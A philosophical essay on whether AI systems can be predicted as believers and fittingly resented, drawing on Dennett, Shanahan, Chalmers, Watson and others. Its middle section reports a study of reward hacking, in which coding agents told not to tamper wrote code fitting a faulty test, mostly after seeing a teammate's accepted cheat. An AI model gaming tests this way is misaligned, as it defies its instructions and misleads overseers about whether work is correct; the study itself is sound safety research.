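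A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one would also get the full 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room near its setting. The score compares the goal only with blind guessing, so it doesn't show that the thermostat is best predicted as an agent, let alone that it deserves gratitude. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a rule instead, and they call the thermostat borderline because "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees". Neither method measures moral standing, since neither tests whether the system has any regard for others or whether others may demand such regard from it.

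Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would settle for cream cheese, and whether it really wants to stop being hungry. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each has to predict what the other will do, partly by predicting what the other predicts about it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

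This is right about the choice of goals. Ana might say that her program wants to please her manager, or merely that it follows a policy of putting the manager's requests first. If both descriptions predict the same cancellations, she can't use a score based on the cancellations to tell which is correct. But once she has listed the goals and rules she wants to compare and the behaviour she wants to predict, she can calculate which predicts best, and the result doesn't depend on what she would like it to be. Dennett's claim that the stance's success is objective requires only this.

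### What comes next in the text

MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. Whatever the text is, one can always invent the goal of producing exactly that text. A useful test has to measure a later effect of the text, such as whether Ana's client gets a meeting.

One alternative to ascribing such goals is to remember what a language model computes, as Shanahan (2022) recommended in *Talking About Large Language Models*, soon after the release of ChatGPT. He did not object to remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park", which he called examples of the intentional stance. They are harmless because nobody goes on to ask a phone to try harder. But researchers had found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and Shanahan worried that this made it almost irresistible to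 see such models as human-like.

Shanahan therefore insisted on separating the bare model from the larger system around it. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the bare model calculates which words are likely to come next in text of this kind. It may well produce "Neil Armstrong", but Shanahan denied that it really knows who walked on the Moon. The model can also continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", he pointed out, and nobody would describe this as knowing *that* twinkle twinkle little.

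This design-stance description predicts a bare model's behavior well. A bare model given only the question "What country is to the south of Rwanda?" may not answer it, because in much existing text another quiz question comes next. Shanahan explained that developers get answers by adding a hidden introduction that presents the text as a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant. Someone who thought the bare model wanted to help would not have seen the need for the introduction.

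The finished assistant still produces whatever text is likely to follow a request, but that description is hard to use for prediction. Suppose Ana asks her program to find an hour for a client next week. To predict which text is likely, she has to ask what a competent assistant would do, given that Tuesday is full and the client dislikes early mornings. She has to take the intentional stance toward the assistant to get a prediction about the program from the design stance.

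Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model is just a text predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. Shanahan denied this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He said he had been asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he described a scale on which it becomes more appropriate as developers add abilities. A simple chatbot sits low on this scale because it can't, for example, walk across the room to check whether a pot is full of water and then change its answer. Systems that can see images, fetch web pages or run code sit higher, and systems that control a robot sit higher still.

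Ana's program has no body, but it can open her calendar to see whether the client has accepted, and it proposes another time if he has declined. It can therefore check the facts to a limited extent. By Shanahan's standard, she needs fewer caveats when she says what her program believes than he did when he wrote about chatbots in 2022.

### Beliefs, quasi-beliefs or neither

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim without qualification that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, which can know, believe, desire and wonder about things (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They argue that people make sense of chatbots by ascribing a whole network of such attitudes to them at once.

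One worry is that people also treated ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, as an agent. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question, yet some users thought it understood them. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with today's language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language models can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that even if the models stayed consistent, this wouldn't show that users are right about them, and might only strengthen the same illusion.

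The first objection is serious on Dennett's view, because a system that loses track of the conversation becomes harder to predict from its beliefs. The second is less of a problem for him. Anyone who had seen ELIZA's routine could predict it better from that routine than from beliefs, so it failed his test, as did the wasp that kept inspecting her burrow. If users can keep predicting a newer system from its beliefs for months, and no simpler description works as well, then on Dennett's 1981 view the system is a believer. Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is really like, and they find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality. They therefore want evidence of something beyond successful prediction, and Dennett denied that there was anything further to find.

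They are more convincing when they warn against trusting the impression itself. They cite an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers described the movements of a few geometric shapes as chases, fights and escapes. Since people see purposes even in moving triangles, a user's sense that her chatbot wants something is weak evidence that it does. Her sense is better evidence if she can use it to correctly predict what the chatbot will do.

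*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite extreme from Cappelen and Dever. It argues that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. But it allows that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what the models produce. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't affect prediction. When the program writes "I've moved your two o'clock to Thursday", Ana can expect to find the meeting on Thursday, whether or not the sentence meant anything.

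In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for stable dispositions suggestive but not decisive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, which in people don't usually change when a question is rephrased.

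The philosopher David Chalmers avoids much of this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with that belief, whether or not the system really has it.

Quasi-beliefs are enough to predict what a program will do. Whether they are enough to justify resenting it depends on what real beliefs are. If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, as Dennett held in 1991, then a quasi-belief that picks out such a pattern is a belief. But if Stich is right that beliefs are internal states of a particular sort, a system could have quasi-spite without having any spite.

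### A cheat that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides a good case for comparing the stances. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Cheating agents typically wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

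Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

From the intentional stance, we might predict this by supposing that the agents want their code accepted and have learned from the record how to get it accepted. From the design stance, we might predict it by supposing that training has made language models continue whatever text they are given in the same manner, so agents that read a cheat tend to write one. Both suppositions fit the 94%, but they lead to different predictions in Vaid's other experiments.

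| What Vaid changed | Prediction if agents want acceptance | Prediction if agents imitate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, without showing them a cheat | More cheating | No change | 30 of 68 cheated, against 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such message |
| Showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed | More cheating | No increase | 14% cheated, against none with an empty record |
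| Added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | Much less cheating | Little change | Cheating fell from 96% to 68% |
| Had an honest agent post a warning about the faulty test and the rule, where the record carried no labels | No change | Unclear | Cheating fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 |

Imitation doesn't explain the first two results, since those agents had no cheat to imitate. A simple desire for acceptance doesn't fully explain the other two. It can partly explain why so many agents cheated after the audit, because they could run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat still passed. But it doesn't easily explain why the warning reduced cheating, since the warning didn't make a cheat less likely to pass.

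In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) cheated too, even though the cheat was almost always marked as rejected. Rejecting cheats therefore reduced cheating somewhat, but these agents still cheated far more often than agents working alone.

Vaid prefers the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. He adds that the record may supply a method, since it contains working code that passes a test they couldn't pass honestly. Together these give a fuller intentional account, in which the agent wants to finish the task, gives some weight to the rule, and takes an accepted cheat as a sign that nobody enforces the rule. We might predict a new employee's behavior in the same way if she finds that her colleagues pad their expenses and the accounts department always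 pays. The account also fits what happened after an honest agent's warning, when 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% cheated if it marked the cheat as accepted.

However, an observer who attributes enough desires to an agent can fit almost any result after the fact. Some results still don't fit well. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If the agents needed only permission and a method, it shouldn't matter so much who wrote the cheat. Perhaps they imitate code more readily when it resembles their own, which would favour the design stance.

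Language models also behave differently from one another. When agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this may not be a lasting difference between the companies. To predict the 84 honest reports, one would have to know what the particular model gives weight to. Nobody could have predicted them from the general fact that language models imitate their context, or from a general claim that they seek reward.

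Vaid's figures also show that a goal-directedness score can't, by itself, distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. If we treat each submission as a choice between passing and failing the faulty test, agents that cheated 94% of the time score about 0.47 nats for the goal of passing. The agents working alone, which cheated 7% of the time, score about 0.44 because they avoid passing almost as reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative sign, which would separate the two groups.

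For systems like these, the intentional stance seems to be the best place to start. It led us to look at what the agents had reason to think would be accepted, and it worked in cases where they had nothing to imitate. The design stance helps with what the intentional stance doesn't predict. Someone who has read the study can also predict from its results alone that about nine in ten gpt-5.6-luna agents will cheat after seeing a cheat that was accepted, just as the asylum attendant relied on her patient's record. None of these predictions required us to assume that the agents bore anyone ill will.

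The evidence is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. People may predict a calendar program or a companion chatbot better in some other way.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

So far "the program" has meant whatever Ana is predicting. But a company can run the same model's weights (its internal numbers) on many computers at once, in thousands of separate conversations. So when Ana says the program wants something, she might mean the weights, one running copy of them, or the character that appears in her conversation.

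In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem came in the same conversation as the first, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, and the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. The weights were the same throughout. An observer who attributed the increased readiness to cheat to the weights would have expected it to carry over to the fresh agents, but it was mostly confined to the original conversation.

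Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the four candidates that Chalmers considers for what we are talking to when we use a language model: the model, an instance of it on particular hardware, a virtual instance, and a thread, meaning a conversation together with its memory. Chalmers argues for virtual entities tied to such threads. Congdon objects that this account covers the mechanics of the exchange but neglects experience. The objection may be fair if the question is about minds, but someone who only wants to predict what the program will do next can leave experience aside.

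Particular hardware is the least useful candidate. One computer may process Ana's first message and another her second, but that gives her no reason to change her predictions. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's analogy of an online shopping cart. An Amazon cart runs on many machines around the world, but it is still a real cart in the sense that matters to a shopper, because what she puts in it stays there.

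The weights are a better candidate for ascribing standing traits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in 84 separate runs, so it makes sense to ascribe its honesty on that task to the model. But no single set of beliefs about Ana's client would predict every conversation, because the program takes account of his dislike of early mornings in hers, while in most others nobody has mentioned him. The thread isn't enough by itself either, because two models given the same record may behave quite differently. Ana can predict best by combining the model's usual traits with what has happened in her conversation.

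A thread may also contain more than one character. Suppose Ana asks her program to play a rude hotel clerk so that she can practise complaining. She predicts the clerk's next line by supposing that he wants to get rid of her, but she doesn't expect the program to cancel her real booking. The clerk resembles MacKay's Joe, the bachelor whom the secret agent Bloggs pretends to be. The helpful assistant may seem to be the program's Bloggs, the one who is really there.

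But the assistant may be a character too. Shanahan describes language models as role-playing many characters at once rather than one fixed character. On this view, the hidden introduction that developers write makes a helpful assistant by far the most likely character, but there is no Bloggs underneath who has decided to play it. Ana can still predict her calendar from what the assistant wants, as long as the assistant stays in charge of it. Prediction can therefore work with a character that lasts only as long as a conversation, but resentment needs a target that still exists afterwards.

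### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Vaid included a small example of this. He suspected that an accepted cheat works as permission, so he looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose weights are public.

Vaid used a difference-of-means probe, a simple calculation that looks for a particular kind of information in a model's internal numbers, or activations. To build one, a researcher averages the activations for examples that have some feature, averages them for examples that lack it, and takes the difference between the two. Any new case then gets a score for how far its activations lie in that direction. On Vaid's scale, working alone counted as 0 and being told that cheating was allowed counted as 1. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents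 that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The direction of the difference supports the permission account, but the margins of error overlap, and Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the models companies now use for serious work.

Research of this kind belongs most naturally with the design stance, which lies between the intentional and physical stances, because it studies what the parts of a model do. Predicting a computer from the physical stance would involve voltages and heat, while Vaid's probe would give the same reading if the model ran on a different kind of chip. Unlike the parts of Dennett's alarm clock, these parts came from training rather than from anyone's plan, so researchers have to work out their functions afterwards, much as anatomists worked out what the heart is for.

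Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, thinks this can't succeed for large neural networks. He compares them with a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in a huge unexplained table. The program may pass 120 tests, but since we know of no general rule behind the table, we can't trust it on the next pair of numbers. In his view, a theory of a neural network would likewise be a list of billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict anything from it would be to run the network.

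Worden accurately describes what happens when someone tries to predict a large model from its raw weights. But training can also produce an internal organisation that we can describe more briefly than the weights. Freire and colleagues report on a study by Li and colleagues of a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and when they altered it, the network's moves changed. Someone who knows about this representation can predict something about the moves without working through every weight, although this falls far short of the guarantee that Worden wants for a safe machine.

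The alteration matters because, as Freire and colleagues stress, finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Vaid's probe reads the activations without changing them, so it doesn't show whether the sign of permission helped cause the cheating. His experiments with labels are stronger evidence because he changed the record and watched what the agents did.

Interpretability could nevertheless help where behavioural evidence is insufficient. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system may appear to pursue one goal in familiar conditions and turn out to have been pursuing another when conditions change. If researchers could read the algorithm a network had learned, they might tell which goal it was pursuing before conditions changed. Interpretability could also bear on the dispute about what beliefs are. Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally both behave exactly like Mary, but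 only Ruth has internal processes like Mary's. Anyone who agrees with Stich that this difference matters would use interpretability to find out whether a language model is more like Ruth or Sally.

Even so, researchers can't entirely avoid the intentional stance by looking inside a model. To build his probe, Vaid had to decide which statements count as giving permission. Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about training a classifier to recognise goals in a network's activations. Someone has to sort the training examples first, so the classifier reflects that person's view of what it is to have a goal.

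## What makes someone or something a fit target of resentment?

Tigers and two-year-olds are poor targets for resentment, even though they act on aims, sometimes hurt people, and behave in ways anyone can predict from what they want and believe. An adult who treads on your hand out of spite is a fit target, so the adult must differ from them in some further way, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

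### What the exemptions have in common

In the lecture that Watson reprinted, Strawson exempted a very mixed group of people from resentment, including young children, people with severe delusions, someone under great strain, and the "moral idiot", who has no moral sense. Saying that most of them are unfit for ordinary adult relationships doesn't explain much until we know which capacities these relationships need. A painfully shy man is bad at them too, but nobody would exempt him from resentment if he stole from a friend.

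Gary Watson argued in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987; French translation, Watson, 2012) that exempt people can still show ill will. A child can be mean, a psychotic man can be hostile, and someone under strain can be rude. So an exemption, unlike an excuse, doesn't show that ill will was absent.

Watson knew that Strawson's opponents would have their own explanations of why we exempt some people, such as that their behaviour has causes beyond their control or that blaming them does no good. He wanted an explanation that Strawson could accept, and he built it from Strawson's remark that exemptions suspend the demand for good will. He argued that this demand makes sense only if the person who receives it can understand it.

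A very young child hardly grasps that other people are real. Later he learns that hitting hurts people, but not yet that he can also hurt their feelings. It takes him longer still to learn how much regard others can reasonably expect from him. Until then, he can't fully understand the demand we express through resentment. Angry words often do stop a small child, but Watson stressed that they still fail as a demand, much as a loud voice can quiet a barking dog that doesn't understand the words.

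It is harder to explain why we would excuse a colleague who snaps at you in the middle of his divorce, because he understands the demand for goodwill. Watson suggested that the man's real self rejects the rudeness as firmly as you do, so you would be complaining to someone who already agrees, but he admitted that this was sketchy. If a man is vicious whenever his life goes badly, that viciousness is part of who he is, even if he is kind the rest of the time. It may be better to treat strain as a partial excuse, because the same words express less contempt when they come from someone who has hardly slept for a week.

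### Resentment that nobody hears

Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out the reasoning that Watson shares with the philosophers Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker. A morally responsible agent is someone eligible for blame, and blame, in the form of resentment, is addressed to the wrongdoer. Nobody is eligible for a role without the abilities it requires. For example, a man who can't make promises can't be a bridegroom. Someone eligible for blame must therefore be able to give the response that blame is meant to elicit. That response is to acknowledge the fault, typically by feeling guilty, apologising and making amends, so a responsible agent must be capable of guilt.

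This asks for more than understanding, because someone could follow every word of an accusation and feel nothing.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that blame isn't communication, because people often resent someone for years without telling him. Macnamara replies by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the owner's garage, and private resentment can be a message in the same way.

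Her reply explains how silent resentment can have something to communicate, but not why it must always seek guilt from the wrongdoer. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith think only some resentment does. A woman might resent her dead father for gambling away the money for her education without waiting for him to apologise. A defender of the communicative view can point out that her father could have understood the complaint when he was gambling. But if that is enough to make him a fit target, perhaps what matters is that he could have known better, rather than that he could have answered her.

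### Beyond the reach of argument

The communicative view also faces a problem about evil. Lawrence Stern, discussing Strawson's lecture, wrote that when we morally disapprove of someone, we normally suppose that he shares our principles or could come to share them. This would make resentment an invitation to a conversation. But Watson had loathed the American Nazi in the documentary without seeing him as someone he could have a moral conversation with. In the same 1982 footnote, he described a tension in his own thinking. Responsibility seemed to him to require some potential to respond to moral criticism, but evil people also seemed to deserve blame the most.

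He returned to the problem in 1987 with the case of Robert Harris. In July 1978 Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys in California to use in a bank robbery. Harris told the boys he wouldn't hurt them, and they agreed to wait before reporting the theft. One of them wished him luck. Harris then shot them both. About fifteen minutes later he was eating the rest of their lunch and laughing at his brother for feeling sick. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution. One of Harris's sisters said he told her that he'd had his chance, had taken the road to hell and had nothing more to say.

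If we can fittingly resent only those who might join us in moral discussion, then Harris is so bad that he isn't a fit target of resentment. Robert Wallace counts this as one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory.

Watson answered that not all communication is dialogue. Harris's refusal to talk was meant to express his rejection of the moral community. A small child doesn't yet understand what others demand of him, whereas Harris understood and turned against it. Watson therefore still required that the target understand moral demands, but no longer that the target be a possible partner in dialogue. The same change would allow him to resent the Nazi.

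Resentment then has a rather bleak purpose in such cases, since anyone who denounces Harris has no hope of an adequate reply. Macnamara could say that Harris was able to feel guilt but refused to, just as a pianist who refuses to play is still able to. The newspaper story that Watson quotes doesn't settle whether Harris still had that ability. His sister remembered him as a sensitive boy who wept when Bambi's mother died, but as an adult he laughed while he tortured animals. He may have hardened himself against feelings he still had, or he may have had none left.

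His childhood complicates our reaction in another way. His father knocked his pregnant mother down and kicked her, and Harris was born that night, months early. His mother came to blame him for her misery, and once bloodied his nose when he tried to get close to her. Other inmates raped him repeatedly in a youth prison. This history explains how Harris became cruel and makes us think that we might have turned out the same way, but Watson pointed out that it doesn't show he wasn't cruel. It also doesn't show that he was bound to kill, since most of his siblings went on to live fairly normal lives.

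Watson could neither give up his indignation at Harris nor ignore his sympathy for the boy Harris had been. Craig Agule argues that both reactions are fitting in such cases, and that they bear more on how to blame someone than on whether he is responsible. This seems right about Harris, whose sister could hate what he did and still not want the state to kill him.

### Dennett's six conditions

*Conditions of Personhood* (Dennett, 1976) lists six conditions that something must meet to be a person in the moral sense, an agent that has rights and is accountable for what it does. Dennett arranged them so that each builds on the ones before it.

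The first three conditions go together: a person is rational, has beliefs and desires that others can ascribe to it, and is the object of a certain stance. Anything that meets them is an intentional system, and Dennett's standard is low enough to include trees. Loggers in Maine told him that pines don't like to get their feet wet. Lighting a small fire beneath an apple tree in late autumn can trick it into blossoming, as though it believed that spring had come.

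The fourth condition is reciprocity. A person must be able to take the intentional stance toward others, which requires higher-order beliefs or desires, meaning beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. A cat that wants fish has a first-order desire, but if it wants you to believe that nobody has fed it, it has a second-order desire.

It is hard to show that an animal has these. Dennett followed the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule of crediting an animal with no more intelligence than its behaviour requires. When Fido the dog begs for his supper, he may want his master to believe that he is hungry, but we can predict his behaviour just as well by supposing that he treats his master as a machine that dispenses supper when he begs.

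Peter Ashley sent Dennett a better example. Ashley's dog wanted the chair he was sitting in and whimpered at him, but he didn't move. She then scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and climbed into the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe, falsely, that she wanted to go out. That would be a third-order desire, because it is a desire about a belief about a desire.

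Dennett looked for cases of deception because the facts alone can't explain why a deceived person acts as he does. Ashley got up because he believed that the dog wanted to go out, not because she wanted to. But Dennett had doubts about this dog, because she may simply have learned that scratching at the door makes Ashley walk to it, and have no idea what he believes. The case would have been much stronger if she had done something new, such as growling at the window as though an intruder were outside.

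Some low-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing, which lures predators away from their young. A bird can't have trained each passing fox to follow her, so her behaviour looks like real deception. It is also a rigid instinct shared by the whole species. Dennett thought that if we use the intentional stance only to predict and explain, the bird has higher-order desires as much as any human does. But then these desires can't be enough to make resentment fitting, because a fox that somehow saw through the trick would have nothing to resent.

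The fifth condition is the ability to communicate in language. It depends on the fourth because, on Grice's account, a speaker intends her listener to recognise what she intends, which requires a third-order intention. The sixth is a special kind of self-consciousness, an idea Dennett drew from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Harry Frankfurt.

Anscombe held that an action is intentional only under descriptions the agent is aware of. A woman may know that she is closing a window without knowing that she is shutting the cat out. If we ask why she shut the cat out, she has no reasons to give, and we couldn't have argued her out of it. Dennett considered the ability to give reasons and be moved by them essential to responsibility, though he allowed that people are also answerable for things they should have noticed.

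Frankfurt thought persons also care which of their desires they act on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that the desire didn't move her to smoke. Frankfurt called creatures without any such wishes "wantons", and he included animals and small children among them. Dennett added that to act on such a wish, the smoker has to treat herself as she might treat another person, with arguments, threats and bribes.

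### Why the list can't be completed

Dennett accepted all six conditions as necessary but denied that anyone could show them to be sufficient. He thought being a person is an ideal, which includes being fully rational and treating others justly. Human beings only approach this ideal, so nobody meets the conditions if we read them strictly, and any lower threshold would be arbitrary.

Dennett also thought we lose confidence that someone is a person just when we need it, when we are judging whether they are culpable. To find them culpable, we have to show that they did wrong, knew it was wrong and did it freely. But the more clearly we show this, the further they seem to fall short of the ideal of a person. He concluded that nothing could settle such doubts, even about ourselves. His ideal of a person thus leads to much the same paradox about evil that Watson found.

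The lack of a precise pass mark isn't much of a worry, since plenty of men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest. The argument about wrongdoing is more serious, but it assumes that wrongdoing shows a failure of reason. Dennett relied on John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what rational, self-interested people would agree to under fair conditions. Yet an accountant might understand why everyone has reason to agree to a rule against embezzling and still embezzle undetected for ten years. The evidence of his crime would also be evidence of careful reasoning. Dennett's doubt is more convincing about a killing as senseless as Harris's.

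Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, complained that the conditions are both too strict and too loose. Infants and people in a coma fail them, but we owe both groups a great deal. We can owe care to someone we could never fittingly resent, though, so this isn't an objection if we use the conditions only to decide whom to resent. The complaint that they are too loose is harder to answer. A good chess program may seem to want its opponent to believe that it is planning one attack when it is planning another. It would then have third-order intentions, but the opponent would have no more reason to resent it than the fox had to resent the bird.

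### Could HAL be blamed?

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020), an essay first published in 1997, Dennett applied his conditions to HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills most of its crew. Murder in English and American law requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett quoted a definition on which this can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. He pointed out that the definition doesn't include any emotion, and courts don't excuse murderers who felt none.

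Dennett compared HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He thought Deep Blue had skeletal purposes and beliefs, and that it deserved more credit for the win than its designers, who hadn't found the winning moves. But he thought it couldn't do anything blameworthy, because it knew nothing of the world beyond the board. A human champion might cheat, or might refuse to throw a game even when losing would save a life.

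It also had almost no higher-order beliefs or desires, which Dennett considered necessary for moral responsibility. It couldn't notice its own habits of play, criticise them or discuss them with anyone. HAL can do such things. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, and he admits that he can't put his suspicions about the mission out of his mind. He can also tell the crew he is enthusiastic without meaning it.

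Dennett's last requirement was some understanding of human life, which he thought HAL would in practice have to gain from something like a childhood. He required only a little understanding, since we don't excuse men who can't imagine how things look to women. If HAL meets these requirements, the usual defences become relevant to him. Dennett took seriously the possibility that HAL had gone insane, whereas nobody would bother to ask whether an industrial robot that had crushed a worker was insane.

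Dennett and Macnamara disagree about guilt. Perhaps a court can convict someone incapable of remorse even though resenting him would be unfitting, because to resent someone is to ask him for remorse. But people don't usually stop resenting a killer when they learn he feels nothing, and many resent him more. Macnamara would have to say they are often mistaken.

### Informed or short-circuited

Some people are fit targets of resentment in general but not for a particular act, because of how someone else influenced them. In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett proposed judging these cases by whether the influence worked by giving the person information or through a short-circuit that bypassed their reasoning.

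Suppose a man evicts a tenant because somebody has shown him a forged court order. The forger has exploited the man's reasoning without damaging it. We should excuse the man if the forgery would have fooled a reasonable person, but not if it was obvious. Now suppose a scientist finds that flashing the letters of the alphabet at a certain speed makes a man believe that Mao is God. The letters are not evidence for this, and they would work just as well if he couldn't read. His reasoning could also be short-circuited without anyone planning it, since, as Dennett pointed out, tainted meat or a brain haemorrhage might do the same thing.

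The test explains the verdicts about Tom, who was implanted with the belief that he has a brother in Cleveland. The implant bypassed his reasoning, but he may still be able to reason about the belief. Dennett held that to have a belief is to have endorsed it, if only by not rejecting it, because it fits with one's other beliefs. So Tom is responsible for keeping the belief if he could easily have tested and dropped it, but he is not responsible for what it leads him to believe or do if no evidence can change his mind.

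Dennett also imagined surgeons who make hardened criminals believe that honesty is the best policy. The patients are responsible citizens if they can still weigh reasons for and against this belief, but not if they have become rigidly obsessed with honesty. You would be glad if an obsessed patient returned your wallet, but you would have little to thank him for.

The test doesn't identify who is a fit target. A four-year-old who hides his sister's shoes because a friend told him it would be funny is acting on information, and his reasoning is working normally. The test also has trouble with Harris. His parents' violence damaged him without persuading him of anything, but Watson saw it as a reason for his cruelty as well as a cause, because Harris was taking revenge on a world that had refused him any regard.

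### Three kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker argued in a 2011 article, and then in his book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), that philosophers had been conflating three kinds of responsibility.

An act is attributable to someone if it expresses her character or what she cares about, and we may admire or despise her for it. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgement about what there was reason to do, so it makes sense to ask why she did it rather than something else. She is accountable for it if others can hold her to a demand for regard, and this is the kind of responsibility that resentment and gratitude involve.

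Someone can be responsible in some of these senses but not others. A mother might go on loving a violent adult son even though she thinks she has no reason to. Her love is attributable to her because it shows what she cares about, but she couldn't justify it if asked. Shoemaker thought accountability also requires the ability to take other people's feelings and points of view seriously, which someone could lack while acting for clear reasons and from a settled character.

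His division suggests another way to understand Watson's reaction to the Nazi. If Watson was responding to the man's vile character, his reaction required only attributability, and it doesn't matter whether the two could ever have had a moral conversation. But if he was also thinking "How could you do that to people?", he was holding the man to a demand, and the problem remains.

Some philosophers doubt that blame needs a separate standard. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, distinguishes attributionist from volitionist accounts of responsibility. Roughly, attributionists think we may blame someone for whatever expresses his attitudes, while volitionists also require that he had some choice or control. The dispute matters most for agents who clearly have hostile or callous attitudes but lack some other capacity.

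### Children

Psychologists can test whether children meet Dennett's fourth condition. In a 1983 experiment, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. Three-year-olds usually expect Maxi to look where the chocolate is now. By about five, most children know he will look where he left it, and so can reason about a false belief.

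A five-year-old can think about beliefs, talk and tell lies, but she still isn't a fit target for the resentment we would feel toward an adult. Frankfurt would say this is because small children don't yet care which of their desires move them, and Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample to this. Watson would say that they don't fully understand the demand for regard, though he granted that people may dispute how much children understand.

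The main disagreement is about degrees of responsibility. A nine-year-old who mocks a classmate's stammer knows that it hurts, and the classmate's resentment seems at least partly fitting. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty, 2025) examines a problem with defining a responsible agent as an appropriate target of reactive attitudes. Responsibility may grow in small steps, while the attitudes may be too coarse to reflect each one. A teacher can be less angry with a nine-year-old than with a fifteen-year-old, but can hardly adjust her anger to a three-month difference in age. If a child is nevertheless slightly more responsible than one three months younger, something other than our attitudes must make her so.

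### Psychopaths

A psychopath is, roughly, someone who has a lasting lack of empathy and remorse but can otherwise reason normally. He may plan a fraud for months, predict what his victims will believe and talk his way out of trouble afterwards. He seems to meet Dennett's first five conditions easily. As Macnamara describes the dispute about psychopaths, one side thinks responsibility requires only competence with reasons in general, while the other thinks it also requires competence with moral reasons.

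She lists Watson, Darwall, Shoemaker and R. Jay Wallace among those who hold that psychopaths are not morally responsible. Watson and Darwall think this is because psychopaths can't recognise another person's authority to make demands on them. Shoemaker thinks it is because they lack the empathy to feel what their victims feel about the injury. A psychopath may know that you will call the police, and take that into account, without seeing your objection as a reason in itself.

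Scanlon, Talbert and Smith disagree. Scanlon allows that telling a psychopath that you blame him may be pointless, but thinks you can still blame him, because his attitude toward you gives you reason to change yours toward him. Talbert argues that a psychopath who knows he is hurting you, and judges that this is no reason to stop, has shown contempt for you even if he could not have judged otherwise.

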